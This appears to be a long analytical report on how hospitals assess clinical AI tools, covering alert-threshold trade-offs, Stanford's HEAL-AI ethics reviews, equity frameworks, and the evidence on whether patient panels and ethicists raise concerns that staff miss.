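The team can conclude much less from agreement between the groups than from disagreement. All three groups might like software that writes up consultations, even though it garbles the record of a patient with a speech impairment whom nobody thought to interview. The method also needs more than one group. Some disagreements are about facts, and a developer who wants a more sensitive alert may change their mind after hearing how many alarms the ward already has.

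Finding the source of a disagreement does not settle it when the disagreement is about values. Char suggests that ethicists can resolve many of these conflicts by drawing on earlier work about similar problems. This gives them a good deal of discretion, because they have to decide which earlier problem is similar. Consent to an AI scribe, for example, might resemble consent to a tape recorder or to a medical student in the room.

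### An invented example: two settings for one alert

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and 200 of them deteriorate (these figures are invented). Its alert can run at a sensitive setting or a stricter one.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients caught | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 980 | 294 |
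| Share of alarms that are correct | 14% | 29% |
| Patients classified correctly | 89.8% | 96.3% |

The strict setting looks better on the last two measures and the sensitive one looks better on the first. The percentage of patients classified correctly is a particularly bad guide. An alert that never went off would help no one, yet it would score 98%, higher than both settings, because it would be right about the 9,800 patients who stay stable. Another common measure, the area under the curve, summarises a model's performance across all possible settings, so it is identical in both columns, which describe the same model.

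The sensitive setting finds 40 more patients than the strict setting and raises 686 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra patient. A hospital choosing between them is in effect deciding whether catching one more patient is worth about 17 more false alarms. Testing the model on another 100,000 admissions would make the figure of 17 more precise, but the hospital would still have to judge whether 17 is too many.

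A pilot can settle some of the argument by measuring how much time false alarms take, how many patients nurses would have noticed anyway, and how often staff respond. If each false alarm takes a nurse 15 minutes, the extra ones take up about 172 hours a year. If the nurses would have noticed 30 of the 40 extra patients anyway, the alert helps only 10 of them, with about 69 false alarms for each. Staff may also start to ignore the alarms. If they respond to every alarm at the strict setting, they must respond to at least 75% of those at the sensitive setting to reach as many deteriorating patients (120 of 160). The hospital still has to decide how much a broken night, a needless blood test or a missed deterioration matters.

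Patients can say what false alarms are like, and the choice is fairly easy to explain to them. For someone about to be admitted, the sensitive setting adds about a 7 in 100 chance of a false alarm and a 4 in 1,000 chance that the alert catches a deterioration it would otherwise have missed. One member of a focus group might accept that at once, while another whose father became confused and frightened every time staff woke him might not. Their answers may also depend on how the moderator words the question. The group may do more good by suggesting a third option, such as having a nurse check the patient's chart before waking them. That would make each false alarm less of a burden, and members might then accept 17 of them for each additional deterioration caught.

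An ethicist would raise different concerns. A nurse who answers a false alarm leaves other patients, who may be sicker and have no say in the matter. The 40 extra patients or the false alarms may come mostly from one group. Someone also has to take responsibility for the choice and record the reasons, so that the hospital can reconsider it when it has more nurses or a better model. A good ward manager might raise all of these points without a degree in philosophy, but the ethicist is responsible for making sure that someone does.

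### A completed assessment

Callahan and colleagues append a full assessment to their paper, with the confidential figures removed. It covers software that estimates a patient's risk of peripheral arterial disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. Doctors often find the disease late, and some patients need an amputation. Under the proposal, the software would check patients aged 50 or over who have a Stanford primary care doctor and alert the doctor when the risk was high. The doctor could then confirm the diagnosis with a simple test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm.

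The project was supposed to reduce missed diagnoses among patients who are not white men, but early data suggested that most of the patients it checked would be white. The ethics reviewers told the designers to calculate whether there would be enough patients from other groups to detect any benefit or harm to them. They could not tell who would track the tool's use, who would audit it or what standard it had to meet. Nobody had tested its safety or defined what a safety test would be. The reviewers worried that other people would use the risk score for their own purposes once it was in a patient's record. They also warned that the tool could lead to more heart procedures, some with complications, and wanted Stanford to track these.

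The overall recommendation was to go ahead and design the deployment and its evaluation. That is reasonable if the evaluation addresses the reviewers' questions, since most of them are about things Stanford could measure or make someone responsible for.

The reviewers acknowledge a large gap in their assessment. They interviewed only the people leading the design, so they had no clinicians' or patients' views to compare with theirs. This may explain some odd omissions. Under the heading of autonomy, the reviewers discuss legal liability but not whether patients should know that software prompted their test. The financial analysts note that a large share of the projected profit would come from testing people the model had flagged by mistake, because insurers might object. The ethics reviewers warn about rising costs in general, but they do not discuss a hospital profiting from its own software's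 errors, an issue that a patient who had paid for one of those tests would probably have raised.

The simulation contains value judgements too. It scores each outcome on a scale where a healthy life counts as 1. Giving medication to someone with moderate disease raises their score from 0.85 to 0.90, and giving it to someone without the disease lowers theirs from 1 to 0.95. On these scores, one needless prescription cancels out one useful prescription. The numbers came from clinicians and a published cost-effectiveness study. Patients who don't mind taking a daily pill might accept several needless prescriptions for each useful one, and that could change which setting scores best.

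The simulation is very useful for practical questions that a focus group could not answer. It showed that if a specialist can see only two patients a day, there is no point in having nurses screen more than about three. It also compared a nurse-led service with alerts sent straight to doctors, at different rates of doctors reading the alerts.

Stanford carried out this assessment before the patient panel existed, and its current procedure should produce fuller reports. HEAL-AI has published newer reports on three tools. One helps radiologists write their reports, another is an ambient scribe that turns a recorded consultation into a note, and the third predicts whether an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay will succeed and drafts the appeal letter.

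What to tell patients is a recurring issue for tools like these. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, point out that doctors seldom mention the software that reads an electrocardiogram, even though it affects treatment. Hospitals can ask for consent to an AI tool, tell patients about it without asking, or do neither. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 72% thought it very or extremely important for providers to tell them when AI is used in their care, as eMarketer's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI* reports. The figure was 81% for analysing scans and 56% for scheduling appointments. Stanford does tell patients before its scribe starts recording, according to Stanford Health Care's *What Is DAX Copilot?*

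Callahan and colleagues also summarise five other assessments. The reviewers noticed that a model meant to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department was trained on data from people who had gone there, so it might direct help to those who already seek care. They asked whether software that identifies people having a heart attack would make other patients wait longer for an electrocardiogram. They also saw that a documentation and billing tool could increase what patients pay. The billing tool still went ahead, as did the artery screening. Callahan and colleagues give cost and small numbers of patients, not ethics, as the reasons for holding back three of the others.

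### Assessing effects on society

Several of those findings concern societal impact, which includes unequal access, changes to jobs, costs and public trust. Other groups have developed procedures that address parts of this impact more thoroughly than a 30-day review can.

The most detailed assessment procedure is for health equity. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) presents this procedure, which a network of US health systems and other organisations developed over seven months. It has 37 steps for an existing tool and 34 for a new one, spread over eight decision points from choosing a problem to retiring the software. The steps cover accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and transparency, and each lists the people and data it requires.

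For a deterioration alert, the hospital would first identify which groups of patients already do worse when they deteriorate. It would check whether those groups appear often enough in the model's training data, and whether the model works as well for them. Members of those groups would comment on the design. The hospital would then pilot the alert and keep comparing outcomes after launch.

Kim and colleagues separate fairness in the model from equity in health. An alert might be equally accurate for everyone and still increase inequality, because only well-staffed wards can answer it in two minutes. The model that predicts missed appointments raised a similar problem, since the harm came from double-booking the slots rather than from the prediction.

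Patients take part at seven of the eight decision points. Only executives, operational managers and clinicians take part at the other, where the hospital sets its equity objectives and chooses how to measure fairness. Leaving patients out of this decision is unfortunate because, as the two alert settings show, the choice of measure can determine the result.

Data scientists and a project manager at Duke tried the procedure on a model for sepsis in children. The manager thought it took quite a bit of work but was reasonable. But Duke had built that model itself, whereas most hospitals buy AI from companies that may not share their training data. Kim and colleagues accept that hospitals could not apply every step to every tool without a lot of support. They also worry that a hospital could use the procedure as a "rubber stamp" by choosing patients or analyses that make a tool look good.

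Stanford's Ethics and Society Review happens much earlier and covers more kinds of harm, but it applies to research proposals. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues argue in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that research ethics committees leave a gap, because a study can harm people who did not take part in it.

Researchers who want funding from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) must describe how their project could harm society and how they would reduce the risk, according to the institute's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact*. A faculty panel from several disciplines reads the statement and, if necessary, works with the researchers on it. The institute releases the money only after this process is complete. In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals.

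*Ethics and Society Review*, a page by CASBS, the Stanford research center that administers the scheme, reports surveys and interviews with researchers. All were willing to go through the review again (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design (37% to 77%). These intervals are consistent with a sample of 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence, but those counts are back-calculated. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the diversity of the people involved in the research, misuse of the results, and who was represented in the data.

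Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the review, said in Stanford University's *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape. The absence of complaints is encouraging, but the respondents needed the review to get their grants and were judging its influence on their own work. The survey does not show whether any of the projects did less harm.

In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published a detailed proposal for an algorithmic impact assessment in the NHS. It was for developers seeking access to the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans for training and testing AI. The developers would write down their project's purpose and the ways it could go well or badly. They would then discuss these at a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment afterwards. A data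 access committee would consider the assessment when deciding whether to release the scans. The assessment would be public, and the developers would update it as the project changed.

Publication is the best part of this design because anyone could compare a company's predictions with what later happened. Stanford's hospital, by contrast, publishes only selected reports. But an assessment at this stage cannot include much detail about life on a particular ward, since the developers may not yet know which hospitals will buy the product.

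| Procedure | When it takes place | Who takes part | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL-AI assessment | Before Stanford adopts a tool | Proposers, users, patients and ethicists | A report with recommendations |
| Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle | From choosing a problem to retiring a tool | Hospital staff, with patients at seven of eight decision points | Equity objectives, tests and monitoring |
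| Ethics and Society Review | Before a research grant | Researchers and a faculty panel | A revised plan and release of the grant |
| NHS algorithmic impact assessment (proposal) | Before developers get medical images | Developers, patients, the public and a data access committee | A public assessment and a decision on access |

### What these assessments cannot see

All four procedures examine one tool or project at a time, so they can miss effects that appear only when many hospitals buy the same kind of software. Suppose Stanford's billing tool added $50 to each of 35,000 bills a year, or $1.75 million in total. Insurers could absorb that without anyone noticing. If a thousand hospitals did the same, the total would be $1.75 billion, and insurers would presumably recover it through higher premiums. The people paying those premiums would include some who had never used any of these hospitals,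 and no hospital's ethics team would have interviewed them.

The appeal drafter is harder to judge. In one group of private Medicare plans, patients or their doctors win 82% of appeals against refusals to authorise treatment in advance, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Many people never appeal, so software that makes it easier should help Stanford's patients. But insurers use AI too. In a 2024 survey of 93 large insurers, 84% used it for some part of their operations. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* mentions the comparison with an arms race. If hospitals send more appeals, insurers may respond with more automated refusals, and patients at hospitals without the software could end up worse off. An ethics team can predict this, but Stanford cannot prevent it by changing its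 own tool.

Ambient scribes may spread faster still. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), the Peterson Health Technology Institute expected their adoption to be one of the fastest of any technology in the history of health care. Most hospitals may already depend on them by the time anyone can study how they affect medical records or clerical jobs across the country. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, the Stanford lab plans to group tools that raise similar ethical issues and write a playbook for each group. This would save other hospitals some work and might make it easier to notice when they all report the same problem.

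The necessary data often do not exist. No study has compared how often insurers wrongly refuse claims with and without AI, according to Stanford researchers quoted in *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* (Becker's Payer Issues). Insurers have not released the figures needed for that comparison.

Medical records also have gaps, which can make a good tool look unfair. Kim and colleagues use the same artery disease as an example. A model might flag 100 patients from a group whose doctors rarely test for it. If the records show that 20 of them have the disease, the model seems to be right only 20% of the time. But if another 30 have it and were never tested, the true figure is 50%. A hospital that rejected the model because of these records would leave those 30 undiagnosed. The hospital can find the true figure only by testing everyone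 the model flags, which means using the model before knowing whether it is fair.

Even with complete data, people would disagree about what to count. Before designing its procedure, Kim and colleagues' network interviewed 89 people at ten US health systems and partner organisations, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias. The interviewees could not reach a consensus on the best way to assess an AI product's effect on health inequities. Equity is probably the easiest part of societal impact to measure, because hospitals record deaths and readmissions by group. Hospitals have no comparable record of lost trust, or of how a nurse's job changes when software takes over the parts the nurse enjoyed.

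Kim and colleagues suggest independent registries where hospitals would record their assessments at the start and report on them as they go, as researchers do with clinical trials. This would make it harder for a hospital to drop an inconvenient measure later. Other hospitals considering the same tool could look up what happened, if the first hospital had measured something they cared about.

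## Whether patients raise concerns about hospital AI that staff miss

The usual argument for bringing patients into AI oversight is that they raise different concerns from staff, that staff would not have found those concerns by themselves, and that the concerns change either the hospital's decision or what happens to patients.

These claims need different evidence. Suppose a patient on the panel says that a deterioration alert shouldn't wake anyone at night until a nurse has looked at the patient's chart. If no nurse or developer has said this, the panel member has raised a different concern, and a few interviews are enough to show it. To show that staff would have missed it, we need to know what they would have raised if they had finished the review alone. To show that the remark made a difference, we need evidence that the hospital changed the protocol because of it, and preferably counts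 of how many people the alert woke before and after the change.

### What Stanford reports

The most direct evidence comes from Stanford Health Care, where a trained panel of patients and relatives comments on AI tools before the hospital decides on them. After a year, Mello and colleagues wrote that patients had provided "valuable, actionable insights", and that people with long experience of care at the hospital can point out problems in the workflows where staff are introducing AI.

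The point about workflows is believable. STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption*, from May 2026, describes a panel member, Eric Gries, who cared for his wife while she had a mechanical heart pump and then a heart transplant, and later for his brother-in-law, who also had a heart transplant. He has probably seen more shift changes from the bedside than most people who design hospital software. Mello suggested to STAT that staff might miss things because it is easy for clinicians and informatics leaders "to fall in love with technological solutions", especially at Stanford.

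It is harder to establish what changed as a result. Stanford Health Policy's summary of STAT's report lists alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws as subjects on which patients are "reshaping tech decisions". It does not name the tools, include what patients said about them, or describe what the hospital then did differently. Without those details, the three subjects can be judged only by how likely staff were to overlook them, which varies a good deal.

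Clinicians themselves complain about alert fatigue, which means ignoring alarms because too many are false. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe a Houston focus group of two clinicians and a developer, with no patient on the call. One clinician said that everybody hated the sepsis alerts and had worked out what to click to get past them.

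Staff also know about missed diagnoses, since data scientists measure them whenever they calculate a model's sensitivity. Patients are unlikely to be the first to think of this problem, but they can usefully say how many false alarms they would put up with to avoid being missed.

Overnight blood draws are a better candidate. Software could predict which routine blood tests will come back unchanged, so that the hospital can skip them. Staff might judge it by the money it saves and the abnormal results it misses. A patient might say that the real benefit is sleeping until morning, and ask the hospital to start with the 4 a.m. tests. Night nurses know that patients hate being woken, but they may not be on the committee either.

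Mello and colleagues, who all run the panel or sit on it, conclude from their own experience that involving patients is "feasible and valuable". Neither their abstract nor Stanford's summaries mention a comparison with tools that the ethics team assessed without patients. Their experience is good evidence that involving patients is feasible, but its value depends partly on what the hospital would have done anyway, which people inside a programme are not well placed to know.

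Even HEAL-AI's own files would make it hard to tell whether patients raised concerns that staff missed, because the lab's ethicists combine patients' comments with those of clinicians and developers. If a report recommends fewer alarms, for example, people from all three groups may have asked for the change. In describing its process, HEAL-AI also does not say how often its assessments have led the hospital to reject a tool, or whose objection decided the matter.

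### The Duke survey

Duke University Health System has measured patients' preferences far more precisely, though on a narrower question. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed Duke's patient advisory committee. The committee consists of 2,511 unpaid volunteers, nearly all current or past patients, who answer occasional questionnaires, so it works more like an opinion panel than a council that meets. Of these volunteers, 1,455 (58%) took part between October 31 and December 11, 2023.

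The researchers sent each person three imaginary exchanges over three weeks. A patient asks for a refill in one, about a side effect in another, and about a scan that might show cancer in the third. Either physicians or GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote each reply. The reply was labeled as human, labeled as AI, or left unlabeled. Some labels were deliberately false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

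On a 5-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for AI replies than for physicians' replies (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), and their sense of being cared for 0.43 points higher. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But labeling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label (0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 points compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17).

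The label had a small effect. With an AI label, 78% of respondents were satisfied, compared with 82% with a human label and 81% with no label. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effects of the text and the label interact. If the two effects simply add up, an AI reply labeled as AI would still score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labeled as human.

Most of this concerns preferences rather than problems with a tool, but it includes a little evidence that professionals misjudge patients. The researchers had expected people to accept AI more readily for a prescription refill than for a possible cancer. They found no significant difference, although they say the sample may have been too small to detect one. A prior expectation that the answers don't support is more informative than a surprise someone recalls later, because hindsight is less likely to distort it.

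In a follow-up to the survey, 893 people ranked five ways of telling patients about AI. Duke is adopting the top-ranked version, which was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." A third of respondents ranked it first, compared with the fifth expected from an even split. Staff had written all five versions, however, and patients could not propose their own.

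A fair objection to that sentence is that it doesn't mention AI and credits Dr. T. with writing the message. That is accurate if Dr. T. rewrites the draft, but it misleads patients if Dr. T. only glances at it before sending it. In the experiment, physicians made only minimal changes to the AI's drafts. A committee that counted patients' first choices would adopt the sentence, but one with an ethicist on it might ask whether patients liked it because it told them less.

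GPT-3.5 is now three years old and much weaker than the models a hospital can buy today. Better drafts would probably widen the gap in favour of AI text. The effect of the label could have grown or shrunk as people got used to AI, though Cavalier and colleagues expected it to shrink.

A more recent Gallup poll, reported in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026), suggests that professionals still misjudge patients. Patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume. Human oversight made it acceptable to them, which fits with Duke's respondents choosing a sentence that names a doctor. Patients could therefore make a committee more permissive on some questions, which would be useful but is different from spotting hazards.

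### Who raised what in Houston

The Texas Medical Center in Houston is a complex of more than 60 institutions. In May and June 2025, Ulizio and colleagues held three 90-minute focus groups over Zoom with people who work there or belong to patient groups with a Houston branch. The 19 participants included eight developers and five clinicians, but only two patient advocates and one ethicist. The advocates and the ethicist were all in the last focus group.

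That group disagreed about whether to tell patients when AI is used in their care. The patient advocates and the ethicist generally thought hospitals should, especially when AI contributes to a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a message to the patient. One advocate wanted informed consent in plain language. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own paperwork, and one expected to spend most of an appointment explaining software. A bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should also get permission for each type of suture.

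A physician then pointed out that some models run inside the hospital's software where a doctor can't turn them off, so a patient who refused AI might be unable to get care from that doctor at all. Some participants suggested telling patients about AI without offering an opt-out. Another suggestion was that the duty to tell patients should grow with how directly AI affects the decision or the communication. Under this approach, a doctor could consult a risk calculator without mentioning it, but would have to tell the patient if AI had written the visit notes.

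This is decent evidence that patients and clinicians want different things, but weak evidence that clinicians had overlooked the issue, because the physicians had detailed objections ready. The groups without patients or ethicists also raised several points you might expect from a patient. One physician described patients getting home after an operation and realising they had forgotten how much they were allowed to lift. Another said that before using a risk score, doctors must decide what to do when it crosses a threshold and how often they are willing to be wrong.

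The groups are hard to compare because each had its own topic. The last group's was ethical problems in real use, so it would have discussed telling patients more than the others even without the advocates. Two people also can't represent the range of patients at 60 institutions. Ulizio and colleagues acknowledge that having mostly clinicians and developers as participants may have shaped which concerns came up, and that issues affecting patients may be underrepresented.

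The discussion was research, so it also could not change a hospital's decision. Texas legislators had already settled part of the argument with a new law that requires health care workers to tell patients about any use of AI for diagnosis, regardless of physicians' views on the paperwork. Some of the technical opinions are also dated. Participants trusted a medical search tool that cites its sources and thought general chatbots were too inaccurate for patients, but they were judging the models of early 2025.

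### Accuracy or an explanation

Two citizens' juries in the UK took a more qualified view of AI explanations than professionals who write about AI ethics, who often treat explanations as something patients are owed. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported the juries' views in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each jury had 18 members of the public and lasted five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, with the more accurate ones providing less explanation, and voted on which they would prefer in four situations.

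Jurors favoured accuracy over explanation in the two medical situations, diagnosing a stroke and matching donated kidneys to patients. In the other two, hiring and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time.

The juries are evidence that the public sees some questions differently from experts. They cannot show that a hospital's staff would have misjudged a particular tool, because the jurors were not assessing a real one. The choice they were given has also become less realistic. Today's language models will give reasons for almost any answer, although those reasons may not reflect how the model reached it. A jury now might need to discuss whether a fluent but unreliable explanation is better than none.

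*Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* summarises earlier health AI research that involved patients and the public. In a project on severe mental illness, their involvement shifted the research towards explainable AI. In another case, patients and others helped redevelop a flawed algorithm for allocating kidneys, and patients influenced its moral trade-offs.

These are among the clearer examples of patients changing an outcome, since researchers built something different afterwards. But they come from the design stage, when changing direction is much easier than it is for a hospital about to sign a contract with a vendor. The researchers might also have made the same changes on their own, since many computer scientists were working on explainable AI without prompting from patients.

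The contrast with the juries suggests that patients don't share a single view of explanations. Someone with a severe mental illness may have had doctors dismiss or override them, and could reasonably care more about reasons than a juror imagining a stroke. Participants in the Toronto focus groups for *Exploring patient perspectives on how they can and should be engaged* also disagreed with one another, and questioned whether patient engagement was needed at all. They had all completed a teaching module on AI beforehand, so their views did not simply reflect unfamiliarity with AI. A hospital that asked only one of them would have received a clear but possibly unrepresentative answer.

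### What ethicists notice

An ethicist's contribution is even harder to isolate, because the job often consists of collecting other people's concerns. Char's team at Stanford learned from an interviewee that people had thought of using a mortality model to improve the hospital's figures, so at least one person at the hospital already knew about the idea but had lacked a reason to mention it.

Stanford's published assessment of the artery disease software is better evidence, because the ethics reviewers found gaps, such as the missing safety test, in a plan the designers had already drawn up. The designers might have filled these gaps later, and an experienced quality manager might have asked the same questions. However, the financial analysts, not the ethics reviewers, noticed the profit from mistaken flags.

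In Houston, some of the strongest support for ethicists came from developers in a group that had no ethicists. They said that ethics can be out of scope while they are building an algorithm, and that it is hard to know when to start thinking about it. One compared ethics to computer security, where a team relies on a specialist because not every programmer can be expected to be an expert. These developers were in effect admitting that they would miss things, which is about as close as the focus groups come to evidence that ethicists notice concerns staff miss. But they were speaking about their work in general and named no problem that an ethicist had caught.

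The one ethicist in the study raised a new issue. While others argued over whether to tell patients about AI, the ethicist wanted hospitals to tell them how a given output might be biased and how much it had influenced the doctor. This would require much more of a hospital than adding a line to the bottom of a message, and several of the clinicians pointed out that it might be impractical.

An ethicist can also change what a hospital does with facts that everyone already has. Duke's satisfaction scores, taken alone, were a mild argument for not telling patients about AI. Cavalier and colleagues, whose team included Harvard's Center for Bioethics, still recommended telling them. They argued that people have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would add to the power doctors already have over them. They contributed an argument about which consideration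 should take priority rather than a concern that others had missed, so a count of newly discovered concerns would leave it out.

### Whether user research would do as well

A sceptic could agree that hospitals should find out what patients think but still see no need for a panel. Software companies routinely interview and observe their users. A hospital could do the same with patients, or send them a questionnaire, and give the results to a staff-only committee.

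The sceptic is right about measuring preferences. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, detecting a difference of 0.13 points takes roughly 950 ratings in each group. Duke had about 1,100 ratings for each label. A focus group of four could not detect a difference that small, and its members might honestly report that the label made no difference to them.

Surveys do less well at finding concerns that nobody has thought of. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, 2,202 Stanford patients answered questions about software that records a visit and writes the notes. About 74% wanted their provider to use it again, 19% (416 people) did not, and the rest left the question blank. The hospital can't tell from a yes-or-no question what those 416 people objected to. Some may dislike being recorded, and others may have found a mistake in their notes.

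Small groups have the opposite weakness, because they can explore a concern only if a member has it. The table gives the chance that at least one member does, assuming the hospital picks members at random.

| Share of patients with the concern | Chance that a focus group of 4 includes one | Chance that a panel of 10 includes one | Expected number in a survey of 2,202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 89% | 440 |
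| 5% | 19% | 40% | 110 |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 22 |

A panel of ten will usually miss a concern that affects 1 patient in 100, such as software that cannot understand people with a speech impairment. A survey would reach about 22 of those patients, and an open question would let them report the problem. Hospitals can make a small panel more likely to raise such a concern by choosing members deliberately, for example by inviting someone with a speech impairment to discuss an AI scribe, but they can only do this for problems they already partly suspect.

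Defenders of patient panels can reply that user research tends to focus on a tool's users, who for many hospital tools are nurses or doctors. A deterioration alert may wake a patient at 3 a.m., but the patient never uses the software. Patients also know things about the setting that designers may not, as the patient members of a London data committee argue in their article for Understanding Patient Data. A researcher who works for the product team is also likely to ask how to make the tool easier to use, when the better question might be whether to have it.

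These are good reasons to interview patients, with open questions and some independence from the people promoting the tool. They are weaker reasons for having a permanent panel, since a competent researcher could do all of this with new people each time. Stanford's moderated focus groups look a lot like user research. Unlike new interviewees, panel members have learned something about AI, can compare a tool with the last one they saw, and can object if the draft report misstates their views. Those advantages may well justify a permanent panel, but they help more with following an issue through than with noticing it.

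### A study that would settle it

The obvious test is to have two groups review the same tools, one with patients and an ethicist and one without, and compare the concerns they raise. The study would need more careful design than usual, because several easy versions of it would favour the mixed group even if the patients and ethicist contributed nothing useful.

Any second group that reviews a tool will find problems the first group missed. Suppose a tool has 20 serious problems and each panel of staff finds 60% of them, independently of the other. The first panel finds 12. The second also finds 12, of which about 5 are new. A mixed panel that adds 5 problems to the first staff panel's list has therefore done no better than a second staff panel would have. To test whether a mixed panel does better, each tool needs two staff panels and one mixed panel. The result is the number of problems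 the mixed panel adds to the first staff panel's list, minus the number the second staff panel adds.

The panels should have the same number of people, the same documents and the same time. Larger groups raise more concerns simply because they are larger. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* drew on interviews with 18 patients, 8 health professionals and 10 developers. That sample is good for collecting opinions, but using it to compare how many concerns only patients raised with how many only health professionals raised would favor the patients, because there were more than twice as many of them. Equal sizes are also fairer to staff, since each patient in the mixed panel takes the place of a clinician or data scientist who might have caught a technical fault.

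Someone outside the study would then merge the lists, remove duplicates and rewrite every concern in the same plain style, so that a phrase like "when my husband was on the ward" did not reveal which panel the concern came from. Raters who don't know which panel raised a concern would score how serious it is, whether it is true of the tool and whether the hospital could do anything about it. Since seriousness is partly a matter of values, the raters should include both patients and clinicians, and the study should report the two groups' scores separately to show whether only the patients consider the patients' concerns serious.

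Such a study is feasible. If the mixed panel's advantage averaged one serious concern per tool, with a standard deviation of two, a study of about 32 tools would have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would take almost three years at Stanford's planned rate of one assessment a month, but four hospitals working together could finish in eight months. They could add a panel with patients but no ethicist, to separate the patients' contribution from the ethicists', and a staff panel that receives a good user research report. They could also ask a current language model to list what patients might worry about, a comparison that would be easy to add and might show that the model does as well as the panels.

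To find out whether the concerns change anything, the hospitals could randomly choose which panel's list the AI committee sees for each tool. They would record whether the committee approved the tool and on what conditions, then check a year later which of the predicted problems had occurred. This part needs many more tools, because most decisions will probably be the same whichever list the committee sees. No hospital should withhold a serious warning for the sake of an experiment, so an independent reviewer could read all the lists and pass on anything dangerous.

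A hospital can start with a much simpler test than the full study. Before the ethics team speaks to any patients, staff list every concern they have about the tool and what they expect patients to say, then date the list and put it away. After the review, someone compares the list with what the patients said and what the hospital changed. This proves less because it has no control group, but it takes perhaps an hour per tool, and after a dozen tools the hospital would know how often patients had raised something staff had not listed.

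## What studies of lay members on other health bodies found

Nobody appears to have compared hospital AI committees with and without patient members. But researchers have made that comparison when health centers set priorities and when doctors drafted a guideline. They have also sat in on institutional review boards, which have included outsiders for decades. Whether the results apply to AI committees depends on how technical the work is, how many items each body reviews, what power it has and how easily it can reverse a decision.

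### Whether patients change what a group chooses

In 2010 the health authority of Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with 145,000 people, required its six local health centers to set priorities for improving the care of chronic disease. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues turned the exercise into a randomised trial, reported in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (2014). Each center chose from the same list of 37 quality indicators, such as whether patients could get a timely appointment, and its choices went into its financial contract with the authority.

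In all six communities, a total of 83 patients first attended a one-day meeting where they described their care, learned about local services and each picked five indicators. The researchers then randomly assigned three communities to set priorities with patients and three to set them without. In the first three, professionals saw how the patients had voted, then spent two days working out priorities with five or six of those patients. In the others, professionals met alone for two days without seeing the votes.

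The professionals who met alone put more weight on reducing emergency room visits, collaboration between health organisations and the technical quality of care for single diseases. The mixed groups put more weight on access to primary care, support for self-care, patients' participation in clinical decisions and partnerships with community organisations. The groups differed most over timely appointments, which patients ranked second. None of the professionals in the three communities where patients did not take part chose timely appointments, while professionals who met with patients shifted towards prioritising them.

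Patients also gave up some of their support for measuring respect and empathy, which few professionals had backed, and moved towards self-care support, which professionals favoured. On an AI committee, a patient who wanted a very sensitive alert might likewise accept a less sensitive one after hearing how many nurses work at night. The trial cannot show whether patients in such discussions learn something or defer to the professionals.

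Boivin and colleagues report that involving patients increased agreement between patients and professionals by 41%. This figure is a difference between correlation coefficients, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient rose from 0.27 to 0.69 with patients and from 0.18 to 0.19 without them. People who spend two days trying to agree will probably vote more alike afterwards, so the change in the priorities is better evidence of influence. The study also included only six communities. If patients made no difference, the three communities with the highest agreement would still all be in the group with patients one time in 20.

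Involving patients cost an average of $9,427 per community, which raised the cost of the exercise by 17%. Reaching agreement also took 10% longer. About a third of the money went on patients' time, meals and travel, and another 29% on coordinating recruitment. A hospital that spent this much on each of 12 AI tools a year would pay about $113,000, though it could recruit one group for all of them.

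The trial supports asking patients about AI when everyone knows the options and the dispute is over how much each one matters, as with the two settings of a deterioration alert. It is much weaker evidence on whether patients spot hazards, because the researchers drew up the list of 37 indicators from published ones before the trial began. They added two of these after patients and professionals commented on a draft, but nobody could add more during the trial.

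An AI committee also usually considers one tool at a time. The Quebec patients could push for appointments over other priorities, but a patient reviewing a deterioration alert has no obvious way to say that the hospital should have bought better booking software instead. A committee that ranked a year's proposals would be closer to the Quebec exercise, and patients might have more influence on the ranking than on any single approval.

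The patients in Quebec had a day's preparation, $100 a day, a professional moderator and several other patients in the room, which is far more support than a patient on a committee normally gets. Boivin and colleagues note that committees chaired by professionals commonly have one or two patient representatives with no structured preparation. Their result is therefore weak evidence for a single patient seat. It also combines the effects of the votes and the discussion, so it cannot show whether a survey would have been enough.

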